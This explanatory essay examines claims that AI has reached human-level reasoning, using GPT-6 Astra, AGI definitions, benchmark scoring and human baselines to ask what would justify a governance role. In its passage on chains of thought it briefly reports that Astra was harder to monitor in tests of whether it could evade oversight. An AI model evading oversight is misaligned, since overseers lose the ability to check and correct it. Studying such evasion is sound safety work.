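# Can AI reason at a human level, and what would show it for a governance role?

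## The claim, the systems and the roles

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though researchers disagree about which tasks count and how well the system must do them. The term began in a small research community, but the idea now matters to public administration too. A machine that reasons as well as a person may seem suited to work that people do by reasoning, such as hearing appeals, awarding benefits or advising ministers. Whether that follows depends on what "reasons at a human level" means. Two statements from September 2026 made the question concrete.

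On 3 September OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). He also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026). He stressed Astra's ability to use a computer as a person would, filling in forms and moving through web pages and spreadsheets. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he thought this could count as the start of the AGI era. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this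 blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one might be the one to cross most people's threshold.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and it had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, as The Next Web pointed out in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). This financial interest is a reason to want a test of the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. Huang's post contained neither a test nor a definition. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the September post didn't mention this definition.

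Neither man named a test that would settle the matter, though Brockman came closer. On launch day he posted that ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI systems, was "now saturated", meaning that scores on it had almost no room left to rise (reproduced in Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the games, described the result as meaningful progress in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

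### Five terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week that OpenAI released Astra. If an institution spends a year testing a frontier model, newer models will probably have overtaken it by the time the results are ready.

A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Developers read it to check what the model is doing, but according to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. A chain of thought can look much like a judge's written reasons, but the resemblance does not show that it has the same value.

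An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a file system. In OpenAI's demonstration video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. This matters for public work because an agent, unlike a chatbot, can send a letter or stop a payment before anyone has read its answer.

A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, during a test or in ordinary use. Harnesses can differ in how they handle memory. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between steps and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

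A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a system plays an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. It has to work out the goal and then reach it, and its score depends partly on how many actions it takes. Keeping the tasks fixed lets people compare systems, but it also limits what a benchmark can show about a governance role, because the work of a court or a benefits office changes with the law and with the people who turn up.

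### Reasoning and planning

Claims about human-level AI often treat as one two abilities that a governance role requires in different proportions: *reasoning*, which is reaching a justified conclusion from information, and *planning*, which is choosing and ordering steps towards a goal.

ARC Prize recorded both reasoning and planning in one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, during a run in which Astra could write and execute its own code. Astra wrote a program that modelled how the patrols moved and another that compared the first program's predictions with what Astra then observed. This is reasoning because the observations gave Astra grounds for believing one account of the patrols over another. Astra also wrote a program to find a way through the maze, which is planning.

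Reasoning and planning can succeed or fail separately. A planner can choose an efficient route based on a false belief about the patrols, and a careful reasoner can understand the maze perfectly and still run out of moves. In a benefits appeal, a judge reasons when she concludes from a medical report and the appellant's own account that he cannot walk a certain distance unaided. She plans when she decides to hear the medical evidence first, or to adjourn because the case can't be finished fairly without a missing report.

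The word "justified" in the definition of reasoning matters more in a courtroom than in a game. A player eventually finds out whether a conclusion was right, for example by seeing whether a door opens. ARC Prize notes that its environments have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. A judge who believes the wrong witness gets no such feedback in the hearing room, so the grounds for the conclusion are most of what anyone can check.

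### The roles and the power that goes with them

A governance role is one with a part in public or corporate decisions that bind other people. Five examples cover most of the proposals:

- A tribunal judge resolves disputes, often between a person and a public body, by finding the facts and applying the law to them.
- A benefits or procurement official decides who receives a payment or a contract, mostly by holding an application or a bid against published criteria.
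- A regulator who drafts rules settles what a whole industry must do, and has to predict how firms will respond.
- A minister chooses between policies and answers for the choice in public; a cabinet adviser prepares that choice.
- A company director votes on strategy and supervises the executives, under legal duties to the company.

These jobs differ in how far there is a right answer before anyone makes the decision. A second official can usually check whether an applicant's income was under the limit, but nobody can check in the same way whether a minister was right to spend money on hospitals instead of a tax cut, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about the choice. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation and governance expert at the University of Sydney, made a related complaint to Information Age about OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by performance at "most economically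 valuable work". In her view, that standard favours productivity over ethical judgement, responsibility and democratic reasoning. If she is right, we could know that a system meets OpenAI's definition and still not know most of what we would want to know about a minister.

The title matters less than the power that comes with it, even when the title is as grand as the ministerial one that Albania gave to an AI system in 2025. There are four grades of power, from weakest to strongest:

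1. Advise. The system gives an opinion or a summary, and a person makes the decision and writes it.
2. Draft. The system writes the decision or the rule, and it takes effect only when a person adopts it.
3. Decide subject to review. The system's decision takes effect by itself, and a person can overturn it afterwards.
4. Decide finally. The decision takes effect and no ordinary route exists for changing it.

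The grades differ in who has to act to stop a mistake. An adviser's mistake does no harm unless an official acts on it. A mistake in a draft takes effect if the official signs without noticing it. At the third grade, the person affected by the decision often has to act, which requires understanding the decision, knowing that it can be challenged and bringing the challenge in time.

Human office-holders seldom have the fourth grade, the power to decide finally, either. Higher courts can usually correct a tribunal judge on the law, and in many countries judges can review a minister's decisions. Letting a system decide finally would therefore often give it more power than the person it replaced. A system's formal grade can also understate its power. If an official signs two hundred drafts a day without opening them, the system that wrote them is deciding, even if the decision is formally the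 official's. A refusal that can be appealed is also final in practice if nobody appeals it.

In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that human judgment, oversight and control had to be preserved "forever", and that people remain responsible for what happens at their companies. He was talking about businesses and technology in general, not public office, and he did not ask for AI to be given the upper grades. Still, someone can believe both that AGI has arrived and that a machine should not have the final say, and Brockman, the most prominent holder of the first view, seems to believe both.

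### Four blanks in the claim

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson responded in the same article by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what? Across which environments? Under what conditions?" She also asked about tools and memory. Her questions fit fairly naturally under four details that a claim of human-level performance must specify before anyone can test it: the system version, the tasks, the humans and the conditions. The Astra results show how much each detail can change the answer.

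The system version includes the harness and the settings as well as the model's name. With its reasoning effort at the maximum, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low effort but 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", so more effort did not always raise the score. *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, in Live Science, relayed a report that a pre-launch draft gave Astra's score as 98.6% and the live page gave it as 99.9%. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's results, the first for maximum effort and the second for high effort, so the change may only reflect a different setting, but a reader who saw only the model's name and a percentage could not have known that.

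Scores vary just as widely across tasks. Live Science lists OpenAI's figures for Astra, which scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business workflows across several applications. An office manager might find the second set much easier. Performance and breadth are separate dimensions; Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow. A high score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would handle an office workflow, and even weaker evidence of how well it would handle a contested hearing.

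The humans in ARC-AGI-3 were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. Leaving out the people who didn't finish a level probably makes the median harder to beat. The result supports a claim about how Astra compares with ordinary adults on unfamiliar games, but ARC Prize did not set out to compare it with any profession.

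Conditions cover time, tools, money and help. The people in ARC Prize's study had no code interpreter and no scratch pad. When Astra could write its own programs, ARC Prize warned that the result reflected the model and its tools together. Help is the condition most easily missed in a score. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. A record of completed tasks would count this as a success because the model finished the job, but Halperin spent three hours "babysitting" it.

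Suppose a tribunal hears appeals from people who were refused a disability benefit, and a supplier offers it a system that "decides appeals at a human level".

The version would have to include the model and its release, the effort setting, the harness, the exact instructions and the edition of the legal database that the system searches. Changing any of these makes a different system, and suppliers do change them. For example, OpenAI updated Codex, one of its harnesses, alongside the release of Astra. A tribunal that finished its trial the week before that release would not have tested the new model or the new harness.

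The supplier's phrase doesn't define the tasks carefully enough. Deciding an appeal includes reading the authority's refusal and the medical reports, and questioning an appellant who may be ill, nervous and without a lawyer. It also includes choosing between conflicting accounts, applying the statutory criteria as they stood on the relevant date, and giving reasons the losing side can follow. Testing the system only on paper files would cover perhaps half of these tasks.

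The natural human comparison group is judges who regularly hear these appeals. Law students would be cheaper to recruit, and members of the public cheaper still, but neither would otherwise decide the appeal. The judges will sometimes disagree with one another, and the tribunal should know how often before it treats a system's disagreement with one judge as an error.

The judges and the system should have the same file, the same access to the law and comparable time. The cases should be a random sample of the appeals people actually lodge, including those with missing pages and bad handwriting. Nobody should tidy the file for the system. If someone does, the hours spent should count as part of its cost.

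With the blanks filled in, the supplier's claim might be that this release of the model, with this harness and these instructions, decides disability-benefit appeals on the papers as accurately as the tribunal's own judges, on a random sample of last year's cases, with the same file and the same time per case. The tribunal would still have to agree on how to score accuracy, perhaps by having a panel of senior judges decide each case without knowing which answer came from the machine. This claim is much narrower than "AGI has arrived", and it is worth testing because it could turn out to be false. It doesn't cover oral hearings or laws passed since the sample. It also doesn't settle the grade of power, because a tribunal could accept the whole claim and still allow the system only to draft.

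## What counts as artificial general intelligence

A tribunal can fill in those blanks for its own appeals because it knows what its judges do, but researchers have never agreed how to fill them in for thinking as a whole, as a definition of AGI requires. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could be used in place of human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book that tied AGI to autonomous self-control and to learning to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created.

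Definitions have multiplied since. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted them by what each counts as an achievement. He then tested under each definition the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on learning efficiency, on psychological test batteries and on a graded scheme of capabilities, and he could not decide it under the economic definition without evidence about jobs. He did the selection and scoring alone, and his evidence stops in 2025, so the individual verdicts shouldn't carry much weight. The variation between verdicts is harder to dismiss, because he judged the same systems each time.

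### Achieving goals and learning skills

Legg returned to the problem with Marcus Hutter in 2007. In *Universal Intelligence* they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), taken over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, scaled to be at most 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is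 the sum of the weighted rewards.

Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, called this the best case he knew of for a universal notion of intelligence. The definition is useful for thinking about intelligence, but nobody can calculate Υ exactly because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The weighting is a worse problem for public work. A faithful simulation of a benefits tribunal would need a very long program, so its weight would be practically nil, and an agent could decide every appeal wrongly with no visible change in its score. The formula also needs a reward, and nobody provides one for believing the right witness.

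François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by performance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises his argument that high scores show skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two chess players are equally strong, but one has played a hundred games and the other ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

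Learning speed matters in government whenever a new statute has no past decisions to learn from. But it doesn't measure how well the system eventually performs. An office that has processed the same form for twenty years will care about the software's error rate, and probably not about how much data the software needed to reach it.

### Ranks and wages

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2023), grades systems by how well they perform and how widely. The lowest level is "emerging", and the levels above it compare systems with skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. According to Aguilera Briones, the framework placed frontier language models at the "emerging" level for generality, and no public system had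 reached "competent AGI".

Morris and colleagues graded autonomy separately from performance, on a scale from a tool under human control to an independent agent. That was sensible, because a high performance rating then doesn't determine how much power to give a system. They did not supply a fixed set of tasks, so two assessors could place the same model at different levels without either making a mistake.

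OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because output is easier to observe than intelligence. But "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and a system might meet any of these three standards by writing software, keeping accounts and answering customers, without doing any of the work of a court.

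Some commercial rights also depend on the definition of AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI updated their agreement in October 2025, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft keeps certain special rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares it has reached AGI, a claim that an expert panel must now verify. The article raises the question of how the panel would decide, which is a fair one because the term has at least six meanings.

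### Ten domains at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify AGI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test scores. The paper takes ten broad domains from the theory and gives each ten points. A system that scores all 100 points is an AGI.

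| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Nearly two-thirds of the 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers things like remembering the name of someone met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. An official without this ability would need to be told about each new circular again every morning. A harness that saves notes can supply part of what is missing, so the zero is a better measure of the model alone than of a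 deployed system.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights to favour breadth, and some of the results are odd. Planning is worth one point in a hundred, the same as keeping a musical beat. Avoiding made-up facts, on which both models scored zero, is worth four, the same as transcribing speech. A system could therefore reach 96% while inventing case citations. Nobody designing a score for judges would use these weights, but the paper doesn't offer such a score. Its stated subject is "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and it leaves out specialised know-how, which would include most of what a lawyer learns.

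### One domain near zero

Adding up points lets a system make up for a failure in one domain with strength in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence doesn't work that way, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on storage, so that the weakest part limits the whole. He replaced the ordinary average with a family of averages that an exponent p controls:

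AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where each s is the score in one domain and n is the number of domains. When p is 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (multiply the n scores together and take the nth root), and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Take a system that scores 100 in one domain and 1 in another. Its ordinary average is 50.5, its geometric mean 10 and its harmonic mean about 2.

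Fourati applied this to the ten-domain scores, using a total of 58% for GPT-5, where Hendrycks and colleagues' paper gives 57%. The geometric mean was 16% and the harmonic mean was zero. His summary figure, the average of the curve from p = −1 to p = 1, was 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. GPT-5 therefore looks more than halfway to AGI by its total score, but about a quarter of the way by Fourati's summary figure.

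GPT-5's single zero, for memory storage, accounts for most of the gap between its ordinary average of 58% and its geometric mean of 16%. Fourati simulated a model with 30% in that domain and GPT-5's scores everywhere else. The ordinary average rose only to 61%, while the geometric mean rose to about 55%.

That sensitivity is also the method's weakness. A geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of one in a million. No evidence supports that particular number. A floor of one in a thousand would nearly double GPT-5's geometric mean, to about 31%, with no change in the model's abilities, and the 24% would rise too. He points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (10% to 18%, depending on the version), but percentages from different scales can be close by chance.

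People are also a counterexample to the idea behind the method. Someone with Korsakoff's syndrome may be unable to store new memories but still able to talk, calculate and reason. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compared language models to patients with such deficits and doubted that the deficits rule out general intelligence. Fourati is surely right that some weaknesses limit every other ability, but which ones do so depends on the job. A tribunal that decides cases on paper files can use a system that cannot process music, but no average over ten domains can show whether it can use one that cannot store new memories.

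In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a taxonomy whose ten faculties differ from the ten domains in the Hendrycks score. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking, has no domain of its own in the Hendrycks score. An official relies on metacognition when she sends a hard case to a senior colleague. The team proposes giving the system and a large sample of adults the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then reporting where the system falls within the range of human results for each faculty, instead of giving a single score.

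So far this is a plan. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are still largely missing. They also exclude a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, from the taxonomy, though a public body would want to know about those first.

Most of these schemes leave out the sense of "general" used in psychology. As Krakauer points out, general intelligence there refers to the correlation between abilities, meaning that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. He looked for the same pattern in AI models by treating them as test-takers. On four benchmarks, a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived.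 Krakauer cautions that this is only a hint, because the later group contained just four models. Institutions rely on the human correlation when they hire. A law exam tests a small part of a judge's work but predicts the rest fairly well. If abilities are less correlated in machines, the same exam predicts less about how a machine would do the rest of the job.

### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current large language models have general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published earlier in *Noema*, made a similar argument. It compared such models with ENIAC, the slow and unreliable machine of 1945 that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

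Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises the *Nature* argument. The four academics first rejected requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection and mastery of every field, and any requirement to work as a human brain does. They then looked for evidence in three tiers. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier is gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. They did not require the top tier, revolutionary discoveries, because few humans would reach it. They judged that frontier models had passed the lower two tiers.

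An experiment supports the claim about conversation. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a version of the Turing test in which people talked for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They chose the model 73% of the time.

Their first step seems right, since a definition of human-level intelligence that excludes most humans is flawed. Their replacement has problems, though. Daniel Story, also commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that the essay starts from a human-centred standard, a system able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred bias. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects to the essay's slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI". More careful wording could probably fix both problems.

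Clearer wording would not fix the weakness in inferring intelligence from behaviour. Chen and his co-authors argue that we credit other people with understanding without looking inside their heads, so we shouldn't demand to look inside machines first. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied at Daily Nous with an old thought experiment. A vast look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input could hold any typed conversation, but it would have no intelligence. So knowing that a human brain produced an answer is relevant, and taking it into account is not prejudice.

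Part of Maudlin's point is useful even if we don't decide what intelligence is. When a person passes an expert exam, we infer many things that the exam didn't test, such as that she will notice a missing page. Our long experience of people justifies this. We have much less experience of language models, so identical exam results are weaker evidence about the rest of their behaviour. Chen and his colleagues infer general competence from results on olympiads and PhD problems, so they need those results to count equally for people and models.

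Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*, and a longer version appeared as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They make a historical argument and an argument about mechanism. The historical argument is that AGI used to mean robust competence in new situations and that others have since watered it down. The early definitions partly support this, since the book for which Legg coined the term emphasized self-control and learning. Chen and his co-authors reply to the demand for autonomy by pointing to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle may be intelligent, but it would not have met the older definition, though being older does not make that definition more authoritative.

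They argue that behaviour alone cannot show general intelligence, because different processes can produce similar outputs. But they also present Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original standard, which is hard to reconcile with this argument because that definition is based entirely on behaviour. It adds up an agent's rewards, regardless of how the agent earns them.

Their best evidence is also behavioural. In an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, language models often reached the same final classification as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to classify confidently, even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. A test that scored confidence as well as answers would have detected this difference, so the finding supports better tests more than it supports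 studying the mechanism instead of behaviour. For a governance role, it is the most useful finding in the exchange, because much of a judge's work is recognising when a party hasn't proved its case.

Some of the reply is also out of date, because Marcus and his co-authors wrote it before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which bear directly on competence in new situations. They cite forecasts of small productivity gains, but such gains depend on how fast firms adopt a technology as well as on what it can do.

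In *AI and the human mind*, a later letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) extends the argument about mechanism. He argues that the known way language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, and that establishing AGI would require behaviour this mechanism could not fully explain. That standard is too strict, because a complete account of the brain would explain human behaviour too, and nobody would conclude from it that people are not intelligent. Vannacci also overstates how well the models are understood. Bergen told Erika Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

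At least for the models of early 2026, Chen and his colleagues have the stronger case if AGI means broad competence at answering questions and solving problems in text, while Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus do if it means dependable, self-directed competence in unfamiliar conditions. For public office, the concession about reliability by Chen and his colleagues matters most. They excuse hallucination because people also misremember, and they class perfect reliability as a commercial demand that doesn't belong in a definition of intelligence. They may be right, but then anyone who accepts their conclusion has learned very little about how reliable the system is.

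### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs an AGI research conference and journal, compared the model with the tests that researchers have proposed. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the Society concedes that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the G in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

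The list shows how differently people have pictured the goal. Turing's imitation game requires conversation that passes as human. The Lovelace Test requires a creation that the system's designers can't explain. In the Coffee Test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. In Nilsson's Employment Test, it must do the jobs people are paid for. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and proposed treating success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

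The society's table has no measurement of Astra itself on the imitation game or the Lovelace Test, and lists "Prior GPT evidence" instead. Astra's own results come mostly from newer benchmarks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The society counts these results as evidence on several of the dimensions researchers have proposed, but notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on others.

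AGI Society also cautions that what several systems achieve together is not necessarily something Astra can do alone. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. A ministry that bought Astra would therefore not get the model that wrote the proof.

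### Forecasts that move with the wording

Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence depend heavily on how it is defined. Aguilera Briones cites expert survey results in which machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers had a median arrival date of 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

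Metaculus, a public forecasting site, runs two AGI questions. In late July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first question resolves yes when a single system does four things:

- passes a typed Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot contest;
- scores at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what pronouns refer to;
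- reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

For the second question, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, with judges trying to expose it. It must also do well on a broad academic exam and on programming problems, and assemble a model car from the instructions. Language models reached the required scores on pronouns and SAT mathematics years ago. The remaining obstacles are mainly doing everything in one system and, for the later date, robotics.

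In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a much harder standard, which defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, and a comparison group of people with strong forecasting records gave 2047. The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists was 80%, which implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute has also warned that, based on recent benchmark results, its median expert seems to be underestimating progress.

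The dates of 2028 and 2050 quoted for the arrival of AGI use different definitions of it. The 2028 date is for an AI that can play a video game and pass a pronoun test, while the 2050 date is for one that outperforms nine in ten professionals at every desk job.

### From the label to one job

If the Metaculus questions resolved yes, a system would have learned an Atari game or built a model car, but a benefits tribunal would know nothing new about how it reads a medical report. The tribunal would learn more from a Hendrycks score of 100, since an appeal involves reading, reasoning and memory, but it still would not know whether the system knows the regulations.

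The institute's standard comes closest, because judging is a mainly non-physical occupation. A system that met it would be a serious candidate, but the tribunal would still have to test the version on offer using its own appeals. Burnell and colleagues, who have a strong stake in general measurement, say that cognitive tests are no substitute for evaluating a system on the workflows it will handle. Meeting the standard would also leave open whether the law allows a machine to decide and who is responsible for a wrong decision.

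Public bodies also have a political reason to be cautious about defining AGI. Aguilera Briones proposes that before adopting any definition, they should ask who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the threshold. If a procurement rule used the term "AGI" without defining it, the supplier might end up answering all four questions.

Judging that a system is not AGI would also settle little about whether it can fill a governance role. GPT-5 fell 43 points short of AGI on the Hendrycks score, with full marks for arithmetic but zero for rhythm and zero for avoiding made-up answers. An office that checks incomes against a limit can ignore the zero for rhythm, but it could not ignore the zero for avoiding made-up answers.

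## Which humans a system is compared with

Nearly every definition of AGI compares the machine with people, such as well-educated adults or professionals at the 90th percentile. To test whether a system meets such a definition, researchers have to recruit some of these people, give them the tasks and record their results, which are called a *human baseline*. Two teams can test the same system on the same tasks and reach opposite verdicts because they built the baseline differently.

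### How researchers build a baseline

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition that the research group held at MIT in 2025. About forty strong undergraduates and subject specialists worked in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI. The winning team received $1,000, and participants who won no prize received $150.

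The average human team in the competition solved 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken, solved 22%. The eight teams combined solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right. o4-mini therefore beat the average team but not the teams combined, and it isn't obvious which human figure to use. No team had specialists in all four advanced fields, so the average is probably too low. The combined figure is probably too high, because it gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Epoch AI also reweighted the results to match the difficulty of the full benchmark, which raised the human figures to about 30% and 52%. It distrusted this adjustment because the same weighting implied a score of 37% for o4-mini on the full benchmark, where the model had actually scored 19%.

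Recruitment varies just as much. For *Think Fast* (2026), which measures how long a task models can complete without a chain of thought, the researchers found participants through their professional networks. They report 31 participation records but can't say how many different people took part. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests how well models predict the results of scientific experiments, used experts, 74% of them with doctorates, and matched each expert's field to the questions.

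*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, prepared its human participants most carefully. The researchers paid each of 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before seeing the task. That seems fair to the humans, since a model's training has in effect already covered the reading. In a comparison on disability appeals, a judge from another court would need similar preparation, but one who hears those appeals every week wouldn't.

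When people can use AI tools, it can be unclear what is being compared. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the model that also powered the agent, so the test compared a person with access to the model to the model alone. The agent did worse than the stronger human attempt on most tasks, even though its score was the mean of three successful builds. The *TasteVal* experts also had Opus 4.8 to write their code, but they had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI. A ministry whose officials already use an AI assistant would learn more from a comparison set up like the one in *AppSci-Bench*.

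Researchers then have to decide which attempts count. *Think Fast* collected 733 attempts but used only the 495 correct ones for its human times, so the times describe people who can do the task. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. In *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), how well the agents compare with humans depends on whether the baseline is the median or the best team. Three AI agents came ninth, tenth and eleventh in a data science competition with 29 teams. They scored between 0.38 and 0.51, against 0.16 for the median team, but eight teams beat all three. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise the agents as better than most teams, even though a critic could also truthfully call them well short of expert.

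Some human baselines are assumed rather than measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets human performance at 100% on a set of office tasks and on household chores, because the designers of these tasks chose things that people routinely do. People sometimes fail at tasks they do routinely, so 100% is too high.

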